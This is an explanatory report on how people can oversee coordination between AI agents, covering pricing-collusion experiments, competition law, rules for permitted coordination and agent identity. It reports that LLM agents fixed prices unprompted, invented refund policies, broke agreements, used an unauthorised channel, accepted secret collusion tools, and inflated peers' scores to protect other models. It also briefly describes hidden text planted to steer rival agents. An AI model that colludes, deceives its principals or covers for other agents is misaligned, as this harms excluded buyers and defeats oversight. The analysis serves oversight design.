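# Keeping coordination between AI agents visible and accountable to humans

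## AI agents that deal with one another, and why people want to oversee them

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages, setting prices or buying things, to reach a goal someone has given it. Most current agents consist of a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, plus software that lets the model use tools, observe the outcome and try again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Once many principals have agents, the agents begin to deal with one another, and they can bargain and react to each other's moves without any person reading their exchanges.

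Suppose two shops sell similar phone chargers on the same online marketplace, and each uses an AI agent to set its prices. A shopper asks a third agent to find and buy a charger. The company that runs the marketplace is the market operator. It can set the rules under which the agents trade, and it can see traffic that neither the shops nor the shopper can. If the two pricing agents settle on a high price, the shopper pays it without having had any part in the decision, and is therefore an excluded party. A third shop that the two agents kept out of the market would also be an excluded party.

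Parts of this case already exist. Shopping assistants can compare products, fill a cart, pay and make returns for a person who may never see the website, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks "Pay"*. On the selling side, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; revised August 2026) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI pricing tools. In Anthropic's Project Deal, published in April 2026, agents acting for 69 employees haggled over real goods and sold them to one another. The employees took part only in an interview beforehand and the handover afterwards, according to the blogger dgallitelli.

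Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, banks and startups in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute. They found that firms still rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, but that consumers' own agents were starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services.

### Coordination, collusion and tacit collusion

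Agents coordinate whenever they adjust their actions to one another. Most coordination is welcome. For example, the shopper's agent and a shop's agent agree on a delivery slot, which harms no one. Collusion is coordination that benefits its participants by breaking rules or harming excluded parties. If the two pricing agents exchange messages and promise each other not to go below a certain price, they are colluding in the familiar way. Tacit collusion has the same result without messages or an agreement, because each agent watches what the other does and responds.

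It helps to see why that is possible at all. In the simulated market that Fish and colleagues use, take the version in which each charger costs a shop $10. If the shops charge p₁ and p₂, the number of chargers that shop 1 sells in a round is

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁/10)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁/10)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂/10)/0.25) + 1 ]

where the 1 at the end stands for shoppers who buy nothing. If each shop picks its best price given the other's, both end up near $14.70, sell about 47 chargers and earn about $223 a round. A single owner of both shops would charge about $19.20 and earn almost $340 from each. So the shops would like to be at $19.20. But a shop that slips down to $16.50 while its rival stays put earns about $410 that round and leaves the rival with less than $200. The high price lasts only if something deters the cut. Retaliation can do it: when one agent cuts, the other cuts too, and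 both lose the extra profit for a while. Two agents that respond in this way can sit at $19.20 indefinitely without exchanging a word, and the shopper pays $4.50 more than under competition.

Fish and colleagues, following earlier economists, define algorithmic collusion as learning algorithms producing supracompetitive outcomes (prices above the competitive level) that no human designed them to produce. Because this definition depends only on results, a high price satisfies it even if no agent was responding to any other. It is therefore looser than tacit collusion as defined here, and the difference matters when interpreting the experiments.

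### Evidence that agents collude without instruction

The best-known early result concerns a much simpler kind of program. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing firms over many rounds. A Q-learning algorithm tries different prices, keeps a running score for each price in each situation, and increasingly chooses the ones that have scored best. Although the algorithms had no way to communicate, they consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, its rivals punished it by cutting theirs for a while, and prices then gradually rose again. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of firms.

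Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit a firm that relies on it, which gave reason to doubt that this mattered outside the laboratory. There is also doubt about what the algorithms had learned. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites work suggesting that some of them stop exploring too soon and never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. The buyer is no better off, but the remedy would be different because there is no threat to remove.

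Fish and colleagues addressed the first doubt by using a model that needs no training for the task. GPT-4 set the price for each of two firms over 300 rounds. For each firm, it received the prices and that firm's sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, plus its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions, written in lay terms, were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the rival was a machine. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two wordings, one repeating that profit was the goal and the other mentioning that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. The profit wording led to markedly higher prices, with total profits close to what a monopolist would earn.

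A shopkeeper could shift the market price with such an innocent choice of words, which is perhaps the most awkward part of the result for anyone who hopes to regulate instructions. Making the seller impatient hardly helped. When Fish and colleagues added to the second wording an instruction to prefer earlier profit, the average price was $16.85 against $16.89, on the scale of the charger. In theory the instruction should have reduced collusion, because an impatient seller gives future retaliation less weight against profit today. The problem also persisted with a newer model. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the wording about profit, and the average price was $17.90, more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

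Besides the high prices themselves, the researchers have evidence of the mechanism behind them. Of the 239 sentences in the agents' written plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. This looks at least partly like tacit collusion. However, the simulated market had only two sellers and a fixed demand curve, while a real market has more sellers and less predictable buyers.

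Bidding agents can also harm sellers. In an auction experiment by the same team, two agents whose instructions stressed that low bids mean low payments each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense. When the instructions stressed winning, they each averaged 0.6%.

None of those agents could talk to each other, but some could in a study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the researchers gave 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, a simulated vending machine business to run for a year, starting with $500 and a few snacks. The agents had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices and deal with complaints. The researchers told them to maximise profit, without telling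 them to cut corners or forbidding it. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email their rivals. Agents invented company policies to avoid refunds, and they fixed prices. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting and called it a "declaration of war". The study shows that current models will fix prices unprompted, but the Gazette gives no figure for how often they did.

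Newer models seem no more scrupulous, though they are less reliable cartel members. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that in a similar contest that Andon Labs ran in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to set a minimum price and immediately undercut them, while Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and made a record profit. Buyers may well gain when a cartel collapses like this, but they can hardly rely on it.

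### Visibility and accountability

People who want to oversee dealings between AI agents usually want visibility and accountability. Visibility means that people can find out what the agents agreed or did. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for it by explaining it, putting it right or paying.

The researchers could observe the Harvard cartel closely because they had the emails and logs of the agents' reasoning. Soltes thinks these logs can sometimes be read as resembling the "guilty mind" of criminal law. Yet Soltes could not say whether the company that deployed the agent, the firm that built the model, or the manager who chose to use it would be responsible if the business were real. Soltes considers holding the manager responsible the most straightforward solution, but a manager who has to check every decision loses much of the benefit of using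 the agent.

Suppose instead that the law makes each shop fully liable for whatever its pricing agent does, and the two chargers sit at $19.20. Somebody is now answerable, but there are no emails, the shopper sees only a price, and the shopkeepers themselves may not know why it is so high. Fish and colleagues describe merchants in this position, who act in good faith and even ask the chatbot whether it would lead them to collude. When the researchers put that question to GPT-4 in October 2024, it answered that it would not. Liability does little here, because nobody can show that there is anything to be liable for. American prosecutors have at least made clear that a firm cannot defend its compliance programme by pleading ignorance. "'The model did it' is not compliance", Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in May 2026.

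Controlling an agent and assigning responsibility for its actions are both harder when the agent is an AI system. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, starts from the economics and common law of agency, which deal with people who act for others. These agents know more than their principals, have discretion, and may not be loyal. The standard remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that they will work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Hadfield and Koh raise a difficulty with liability. Few legal regimes hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor avoid, and a principal who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" has foreseen very little of what it will do. A rule that always held the principal responsible would therefore be new law in many places.

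### What a digital signature proves

Many proposals for making agents' dealings visible rely on digital signatures, though it is easy to expect too much of them. A signer has two matching numbers called keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone can have. To sign a message, the signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the text. If somebody changes "$14.70" to "$19.20" after signing, the check fails.

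When the shopper's agent receives a signed offer and the signature check succeeds, it has good evidence that someone with access to the private key signed these exact words. In a dispute, the shop therefore cannot easily claim that it offered something else. This evidence holds only as long as the key stays secret and nobody breaks the mathematics behind the signature scheme.

The signature does not by itself prove who holds the key; someone trustworthy must also have linked the key to a legal person. Nor does it prove that the offer is true, that the charger exists, or that the shop's owner authorised the agent to sell at that price. The signer could have made up any date in the text. Correctly signed messages do not rule out unsigned ones on another channel, and two agents can put valid signatures on a price-fixing agreement.

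### Three settings

How much oversight anyone can impose depends on where the agents interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

In the first setting, which they call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It writes their instructions, controls the network they run on and can inspect all of it. Trust rests on provenance: the organisation knows where each agent came from. If one company owned both charger shops, their pricing agents would be in this position. The company could read every log. (It could also charge $19.20 in both shops without any collusion, because a firm that sets its own prices is colluding with nobody. The shopper would pay the same.)

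The original example is a case of federated governance, in which several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. They either negotiate these rules among themselves or take them from an intermediary such as the market operator. Each organisation governs only its own agents, and the organisations rely on the shared framework to trust one another. New problems arise because they want different things and cannot see into each other's systems.

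The third setting is the open environment, where no authority governs the whole. The shopper's agent leaves the marketplace and emails sellers it found on the web. It may not know what it is dealing with or whom the other party represents. Reid and colleagues think it is sensible to start from distrust here, and to contain and check every interaction. Some order can still develop if participants voluntarily adopt shared standards and build public infrastructure to support them.

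Risks accumulate from one setting to the next, while any single organisation has less control and less power to enforce rules. An organisation enters the open setting by choice, not because its agents have become more capable. That choice particularly affects two practices that Reid and colleagues call attribution and oversight. Attribution is working out which agents and principals caused an outcome. Oversight is keeping agents' activity visible enough that the humans responsible can interpret it and step in. With a single agent, attribution mostly requires good records. With several agents, even inside one firm, someone may have to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards, and some outcomes cannot be traced to a single faulty agent. Across firms, attribution is harder still because different parties hold the records.

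### Where the institutional approach comes from

One response is to change the rules around the agents rather than the agents themselves. This idea is much older than language models, and discussions of it usually start with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources that each member is tempted to exploit. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, summarizes her finding that communities can sustain cooperation through rules about membership, monitoring, sanctions and resolving conflicts. Ostrom also distinguished operational rules, which govern everyday dealings, from collective-choice rules, by which people change the operational ones, and constitutional rules, which settle who has authority. On the marketplace, a limit on how often an agent may change its price is an operational rule, while a higher-level rule would determine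 whether the shops can vote on that limit.

Ostrom's tools need some care here, because monitoring and sanctions make any cooperation last, including cooperation at others' expense. A cartel also has to keep its members from cheating. The Bay Street Triumvirate had members, noticed a violation and reacted to it.

Computer scientists developed their own idea of institutions separately. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) trace this work to the "social laws" of Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz in 1995, constraints that a designer imposes on all agents in a system to rule out bad outcomes while leaving each agent free in other respects. From the early 2000s, researchers built "electronic institutions", which specify the roles agents can take, the scenes they can enter, the messages they can send in each scene and how they can move between scenes. These specifications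 require no assumptions about how an agent works inside. In an electronic auction house, for instance, only an agent in the role of bidder can send a bid, and only while bidding is open. In 2004, a system called AMELI ran such specifications as live software.

That research distinguished regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible, from enforcement, which leaves it possible but relies on monitoring and penalties. It never fully solved the problem of detecting violations when the monitor sees only part of what the agents do. Tacit collusion is especially hard to detect because it consists of price changes that are each ordinary on their own.

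Törnberg's contribution was to bring these traditions to current agents with a warning attached. Human institutions lean on lasting identities and reputations. An operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new name, so a bad reputation may cost it nothing. Agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. Agents that look independent may share one underlying model and make the same mistakes, so that agreement among ten of them can be worth little more than the opinion of one. They also build practices of their own around the formal rules, as when agents under test at OpenAI in July 2026 found an unauthorised channel and organised themselves through it. Törnberg concludes that accountability has to attach to identifiable human or organisational operators, and offers seven principles, working them out for scientific publishing by agents:

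1. Reciprocal provision of collective goods: access to shared benefits depends on contributing to them, as when an operator must earn the right to submit papers by supplying reviews.
2. Accountable and contestable authority: whoever judges others works under explicit rules, records the reasons, and faces independent appeals.
3. Functional differentiation: tasks with conflicting incentives, such as producing results and evaluating them, go to different parties.
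4. Epistemic pluralism and independence: evaluators come from different operators and, where possible, different models, and commit to a judgment before they see anyone else's.
5. Institutionalised criticism and correction: conclusions stay open to challenge, and finding an error earns a reward.
6. Human direction and delegated autonomy: people decide the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the means.
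7. Institutional learning and adaptation: the people in charge watch for unintended effects and revise the rules.

Törnberg presents these as hypotheses and proposes testing them by placing matched populations of agents, with the same models and tasks, under different rules and comparing what happens. Nobody can do this cleanly with human societies. MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that Törnberg designed and runs, puts five of the principles into practice, but the article reports no results from it. Experiments of this sort could show whether agents stay within the objectives people set but, as Törnberg says, not whether those objectives are legitimate.

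Törnberg's most troublesome remark for trading agents is a brief one, under the seventh principle, that transparency may help unauthorised coordination as well as accountability. If the market operator publishes every price change immediately, a regulator can look for suspicious patterns, but each pricing agent can also see at once that its rival has dropped its price to $16.50, and cut its own in the next round.

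## Deciding which coordination to permit and which to forbid

Much of the coordination between agents can help and harm at once. For example, two shops whose agents share a delivery van save money on every parcel, but each shop also learns how much the other is selling. Someone has to decide which kinds of coordination the rules should allow before anyone builds logs or sets penalties.

Leaving agents to decide which coordination to permit would be unwise. In the experiments of *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing agents secret tools for colluding and told them how unfair this was to the other participants. Many agents accepted, including models that are supposed to be safe, and they often acknowledged the unfairness as they did so.

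### A test for each term

Agreements between agents tend to have several terms. The two charger shops might agree to share a van, to use the same packaging and to keep their prices above $19. For each term, the designer of the rules can ask:

1. Who gains from this term, compared with the same agreement without it?
2. Who loses from it?
3. Did the losers have a say, in person or through an agent of their own?
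4. Does the gain depend on the loss?

Shoppers who accept slower delivery in return for a discount have a say in what they lose, unlike shoppers who pay a minimum price that the shops agreed among themselves. Whether a gain depends on someone else's loss is harder to judge. One test is whether the parties would still coordinate if they had to compensate the losers in full. The shops would still want to share the van, but they would drop the price floor, because high prices generally cost buyers more than they bring sellers.

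Some losses do not count, because the loser had no claim to the thing lost. A shop has no claim to its customers, so a rival that wins them with a lower price does it no wrong. Nobody objects when a fraudster can no longer use a stolen card, even though the fraudster is worse off and had no say. Adding up gains and losses cannot determine what people are entitled to, so the designer has to settle that first.

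### One market, four arrangements

Suppose two firms sell identical desk lamps, and each has an agent that decides how many to offer per day. If the firms offer Q lamps between them, the price is P = 100 − Q dollars. Each lamp costs a firm $40, including delivery. A firm that offers q₁ lamps while its rival offers q₂ earns

q₁ × (60 − q₁ − q₂)

which is largest when q₁ = (60 − q₂)/2. The same holds for the rival, so if they compete, both offer 20 lamps. The price is $60 and each firm earns 20 × $20 = $400. The buyers gain too, because most of them would have paid more than $60. Adding up the difference between the most that each buyer would have paid and the actual price gives the buyers' surplus, which in this market is Q²/2, or $800.

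Now the agents can fix output together, share delivery so that the cost per lamp falls to $34, or do both.

| Arrangement | Lamps sold | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 40 | $60 | $400 | $800 |
| Fixing output jointly | 30 | $70 | $450 | $450 |
| Sharing delivery, still competing | 44 | $56 | $484 | $968 |
| Sharing delivery and fixing output | 33 | $67 | $544.50 | $544.50 |

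When the firms fix output, they gain $100 between them and the buyers lose $350. Buyers pay $10 extra on each of 30 lamps, which gives the firms $300. Another 10 lamps go unsold, and on those the buyers would have gained $50 and the firms $200. If the firms had to compensate the buyers, they would end up $250 worse off than if they had competed, so their gain depends on the buyers' loss.

Sharing delivery harms nobody here, but it could harm a third firm that was outside the scheme and still paid $40 a lamp. With three competing firms each paying $40 a lamp, the price is $55 and each firm earns $225. If two of them share delivery, the price falls to $52, which benefits buyers. Those two firms then earn $324 each, while the outsider earns $144. The two gain $198 between them, more than enough to cover the outsider's $81 loss. Letting the third firm use the delivery service would be a better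 response than forbidding the sharing.

The combined deal could mislead a market operator, because all of its total benefit comes from shared delivery and none from the output limit. Compared with plain competition, the firms gain $289 and the buyers lose $255.50. An operator who judged the deal by its total benefit would approve it. It would even pass the compensation test, since the firms could repay the buyers in full and keep $33.50. But adding the output limit to shared delivery brings the firms another $121 and costs the buyers $423.50. The firms also don't need the limit as an incentive to share delivery, since sharing already earns each of them an extra $84.

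Shared delivery can also make the output limit easier to enforce. As in the charger market, each firm would be tempted to cheat, because it could earn roughly $613 in a day by secretly offering about 25 lamps instead of 16.5. At a shared depot, however, its rival can count the lamps. A good term can therefore help a bad one by making the whole package look beneficial and by giving the firms the information they need to enforce the bad term. Both are reasons to judge each term separately and to check what it lets the parties see.

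No designer will know the demand curve this precisely, but knowing the direction of the effect is often enough. A limit on sales, for example, fairly obviously doesn't help buyers.

### What counts as an agreement in law

Competition lawyers have long separated useful deals from harmful ones. In *Horizontal Guidance* (2023), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains how the Competition Act 1998 applies to dealings between firms that compete or could soon compete. The European Union has equivalent rules.

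The law covers agreements, broadly defined. Firms have an agreement once they have expressed a "concurrence of wills" to cooperate. The law also covers concerted practices, where firms have reached no agreement but "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". A concerted practice exists only if the firms concerted with each other and this led to their later conduct on the market.

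The CMA holds a firm liable for the prices its algorithm sets, comparing the algorithm to an employee or outside consultant under the firm's "direction or control". Two firms whose agents settle on a minimum price by email have therefore probably made an agreement, even if no person read the emails. Agents have recorded such coordination in writing. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) quotes a note that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to itself during a simulation: "my pricing coordination worked".

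Some agreements are unlawful by their nature, or "by object". They include fixing prices, sharing out markets, rigging bids, limiting output, exchanging sensitive information and paying a competitor to delay a product. A regulator doesn't have to show that such an agreement raised prices or that anyone meant harm. In the lamp market, it would be enough to prove that the firms had agreed to offer 15 lamps each, without calculating the $350. Because this category requires less proof, courts interpret it narrowly, considering the agreement's content, aims and market.

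Regulators judge other agreements by their effects. They compare competition under the agreement with what it would have been otherwise, and look for an appreciable worsening of price, output, quality, variety or innovation. An agreement to share delivery would normally be judged this way. An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it meets all four conditions of an exemption in section 9 of the Act: it must bring clear efficiencies, give consumers a fair share of them, contain only restrictions indispensable to achieving them, and leave the parties unable to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

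The condition about indispensable restrictions has much the same result as judging terms one by one. Suppose sharing delivery cut the cost of a lamp to $20. The firms could then share delivery, fix output and still sell 40 lamps at $60, leaving buyers as well off as before. The deal would still fail the condition, because the firms could share delivery without fixing output, and competition would then bring the price down to about $46.67. A similar rule applies to restrictions that the parties call a necessary part of some harmless project. The project must be impossible without the restriction, not just harder or less profitable.

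### Information that firms must keep from their rivals

Agents exchange information far more readily than they sign agreements, so this part of the law may matter most to a designer. The CMA calls information competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence a competitor's strategy. *AI and collusion* (CMA, March 2026) advises businesses not to share confidential information of this kind with rivals, whether directly or through a pricing consultant or software. It also advises them to make sure that a rival's confidential information doesn't influence the prices their software recommends, even if they never see that information themselves, and to take particular care when they use the same algorithm as a competitor.

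Sharing public information is mostly safe, but the CMA doesn't count information as public if it is hard for outsiders to collect. Drivers and rivals can both see a filling station's price board. If filling stations across the country privately exchanged those same prices in real time, *Horizontal Guidance* regards collusion as a likely result, because no outsider could collect the data without driving from station to station. The same data in a free app could help drivers find cheaper fuel. AI agents complicate this because they can collect thousands of online prices with very little effort. That makes more information public in the CMA's sense, but it also makes it easier for rivals to watch each other.

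A firm can also get into trouble for receiving information. If a competitor sends it pricing plans, the authorities can presume that the firm used them unless it publicly distanced itself or reported the message. The presumption applies when the firm knew the contents, for instance from reading the email. It is less clear whether it applies when only the firm's AI agent read the email. A cautious designer would have the agent reject such a message and pass it to a person immediately.

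### Four scenarios, and the gap for tacit collusion

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described four ways in which pricing software can lead to collusion, and the CMA restated them in its March article:

- Firms agree to collude in the classic way and use software to carry out the agreement. In a CMA case from 2016, two online sellers of posters had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to keep the promise. This is plainly illegal.
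- Rivals rely on the same algorithm or data hub, which passes sensitive information between them or recommends prices based on everyone's data. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion. It can be illegal although the rivals never contact each other.
- Each firm uses software that reacts predictably to the market, for instance by following a price leader and punishing price cuts. UK law prohibits this only if it amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice.
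- Advanced AI systems with the objective of maximising profit learn to coordinate, although no human intended it.

The charger agents that stay at $19.20 without communicating are an example of the last scenario. Agents that email each other a price floor are too, if no human told them to do it, but their firms are in a much weaker legal position because the agents communicated.

In *Agentic AI* (2026), Prompers, Ford and colleagues at the law firm Linklaters write that parallel conduct is not unlawful in itself, even when it amounts to tacit collusion, and that enforcers have always struggled to separate it from illegal signalling. Agents give competitors new ways to signal. For example, competitors could hide text in material they publish regularly to make each other's agents raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. Doing so knowingly would be collusion, even though all of the material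 would be on public websites.

The gap has probably already cost buyers money. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit channel of communication.

Forbidding agents to respond to a rival's prices would stop legitimate competition as well as collusion, because a shop may match a price cut either to keep its customers or to punish its rival and so sustain a cartel. The designer also cannot apply the four questions to the terms of an agreement, because there is no agreement. The CMA can instead investigate a whole market and remedy the problem without proving that the firms had any understanding. A market operator has even more freedom, because it can set conditions for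 trading on its marketplace, including limits on what agents can see of each other, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

### Some hard cases

Suppose 200 shoppers' agents together ask a shop for a discount on 200 lamps. The shoppers gain, and the shop loses some margin on each lamp but can refuse the deal. Competition law probably does not cover the shoppers, because it applies to "undertakings", which means people and bodies engaged in economic activity. It would apply to the shops' agents if they joined forces to buy stock from a wholesaler. In *Horizontal Guidance*, the CMA distinguishes joint purchasing, where a common representative bargains openly for the whole group, from a buyer cartel, where the buyers agree privately on the most they will pay and then bargain separately. It helps if the members have written down how the arrangement works and told the supplier that the representative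 speaks for all of them.

A large buying group can still do harm, for example by leading suppliers to cut quality or invest less. The CMA thinks market power is unlikely where the members together have no more than 15% of the markets in which they buy and sell. A marketplace could adopt much the same rules, letting groups of agents bargain together if they declare themselves and examining large groups more closely.

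Rivals also have good reason to share security warnings. One shop's agent might discover a web page with hidden instructions that trick shopping agents into handing over card details, and warn the agents of competing shops. The closest example in the CMA's guidance is social media platforms telling each other about a seller of counterfeit goods. The CMA does not consider this harmful by nature and thinks the information is unlikely to be competitively sensitive, but it wants platforms to share no more sensitive detail than necessary and to document the exchanges.

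The risk comes from anything else the message contains. If the agent adds that fraud is getting expensive and its shop will raise prices on Monday, that second term fails the test. The CMA draws a similar line for trade association meetings, where competitors may mention that everyone's supplies are getting more expensive but should not discuss how they will respond. The agents should also not leave a competitor out of the warnings without good reason.

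Staggered deliveries can look much like a cartel, since competitors are agreeing on when each will serve its customers. Suppose 20 vans reach a depot at nine o'clock and the depot can unload one every six minutes. The average van then waits 57 minutes. If the agents that schedule the vans agree on arrival times six minutes apart, no van waits, and the depot unloads every parcel at the same moment as before. Agents may well need a rule to coordinate this well. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models used it up quickly in most rounds, although they could have harvested it sustainably. Quotas and rationing are forms of coordination that prevent this.

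Yet firms also compete on delivery times. If the same agents agreed that nobody would deliver before noon, the shops would save on early shifts, but shoppers would get their parcels later. The two agreements differ in whether customers are served worse than they would have been with no agreement. Having the depot assign the slots is safer still, because the shops then do not learn how many deliveries their rivals are making.

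The last case involves only one firm. One of its agents issues refunds, and a second checks them but approves some that it has noticed are wrong. Competition law does not apply, since a firm cannot make an anticompetitive agreement with itself. But the customers who received too little have lost money without having a say, and so, in a sense, has the firm, which is the principal of both agents and wrongly believes that the refunds are being checked. Such behaviour is plausible. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all the models tested took misaligned actions to protect another model, and Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) lists inflating the scores of underperforming peers among the methods. The firm therefore needs its own rule, which can let agents correct each other's mistakes freely as long as they report them.

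### The boundary problem

Beneficial cooperation is difficult to tell from harmful collusion. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call this the boundary problem in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, a survey of the ways people have fought collusion in human institutions and how each could work for AI agents. The problem affects nearly all of these methods. Agents with similar training data or designs may behave alike without coordinating. When they do coordinate, whether this is harmful depends on the context, so Idowu and colleagues suggest a separate baseline of competitive behaviour for each field. In new applications, though, nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like.

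The same act can also be right for one agent and wrong for another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) gives the example of withholding information, which is loyal in a negotiator and a failure in a compliance agent. No score can distinguish the two unless someone has specified what the outcome should have been. Researchers can do this when they design a test. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), for example, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues set up their problem so that each action is either "self-interested" and collusive or "socially beneficial". A market operator has no such labels, and a single agreement in the lamp market could be both collusive and socially beneficial.

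Reid and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining algorithmic collusion as coordination that the shared rules prohibit. That makes an accusation much easier to check, since an agent either broke a rule or did not. But the definition is only as good as the rules, and somebody still has to write them with the excluded parties in mind.

A designer who worries about collusion may be inclined to ban anything doubtful. Idowu and colleagues warn that aggressive sanctions could make agents so cautious that they no longer cooperate when they should, and that restrictions on communication get in the way of legitimate joint work. Their study is conceptual, so it gives no measure of how much is lost. The lamp market at least shows how to think about it. If the operator bans all agreements between the two firms, buyers get a surplus of $800 a day. If it permits shared delivery, they get $968 when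 the deal is honest and $544.50 when it conceals an output limit. Let p be the share of such deals that conceal one. Permitting them is better for buyers on average as long as

968 − 423.5p > 800

which means that p is below about 40%. A ban on shared delivery would therefore make sense for buyers only if a great many of these deals were covers for a cartel and the operator had no way of catching them. Better detection lets the operator permit more. For an agreement that saves very little, such as a shared design for packaging, a much smaller risk would justify a ban.

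### Permitted purposes or prohibited ones

In practice, the operator needs a list of what agents may or may not coordinate on. It can list the permitted purposes, such as delivery, returns and security, and block everything else. Or it can list the forbidden conduct, such as agreeing on prices or dividing up customers, and allow the rest.

A list of permitted purposes protects better than a list of prohibited ones against forms of collusion that nobody has anticipated. But it also blocks useful cooperation that nobody anticipated, and a busy operator may take months to add a new entry. A list of prohibited purposes lets new kinds of cooperation start at once, but it also lets in new kinds of collusion, and agents that are good at finding loopholes will have plenty of time to look for them.

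UK competition law uses both a list of permitted purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Its block exemptions list permitted purposes, including research and development and specialisation in production, and an agreement that meets an exemption's conditions is automatically lawful. An agreement outside the list can still be lawful, and the firms can assess it individually. Agreements that are unlawful by object effectively form the list of prohibited purposes. The exemptions also contain prohibitions, known as hardcore restrictions, so that firms cannot fix prices under the heading of research. Even so, firms hold back from useful projects because they are unsure of the law. In *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invites firms in this position to get in touch and says it may be able to step in.

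Individual assessment is slow, and firms usually need a lawyer for it. Agents may strike thousands of small deals a day, so a marketplace cannot leave many of them in the middle category. Agents may also mislabel a deal, by mistake or to get it approved. A marketplace could sensibly check the contents of every agreement against the prohibitions, whatever its stated purpose. It could then approve agreements for permitted purposes automatically and send the rest to a person. The van-sharing deal would go ahead at once. An agreement to set a minimum price would be blocked even if the agents had labelled it "delivery". If 5,000 shopping agents wanted to buy lamps together, someone at the marketplace would have to decide whether to allow it.

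## Tying each agent to someone who answers for it

A marketplace that blocks a price-fixing agreement still has to find out whose agents proposed it. An owner can easily replace a suspended agent, so penalties only work if each agent can be traced to a person or company.

### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into three parts. One of these, identity binding, connects an agent or its actions to a legal person. Someone verifies the identity of the person or company and then links it to the agent, much as a registry links a car's number plate to a driver whose name isn't on the plate. The identity need not be public. A shop might learn only that some real person answers for the agent it is bargaining with. An agent can also be linked to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, their employer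 and an insurer that has taken on part of the risk.

Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Other parties can refuse to deal with agents that lack certain certificates, which gives developers a reason to earn them. But nobody can yet verify some of the most attractive claims, such as a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule. Certifiers may also neglect to check the claims they certify. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing any of the checks it advertised. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from buying one.

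An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its certificates and bound identities attached. The ID belongs to the running copy rather than to the model because thousands of customers may use the same model for different purposes. If a pricing agent starts ten helpers to split up a task, their IDs can link all eleven. Ordinary login tokens cannot do this because each works with a single service and does not connect a helper to the agent that created it.

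### One request between two companies

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built and tested a system that covers much of this. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, software that signs statements about that organisation's agents. Two organisations that want to deal with each other first exchange their authorities' public keys. They share nothing else, and no central body oversees them.

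Suppose a charger shop's purchasing agent wants to know how many chargers a wholesaler has in stock. In the ATI design, the request goes through these steps:

1. The shop's certificate authority issues the agent a certificate with its identifier, organisation, role, issuer and period of validity. The identifier is a fingerprint of the agent's public key, so the agent cannot simply pick another agent's identifier.
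2. The agent signs its request with its private key and attaches the certificate.
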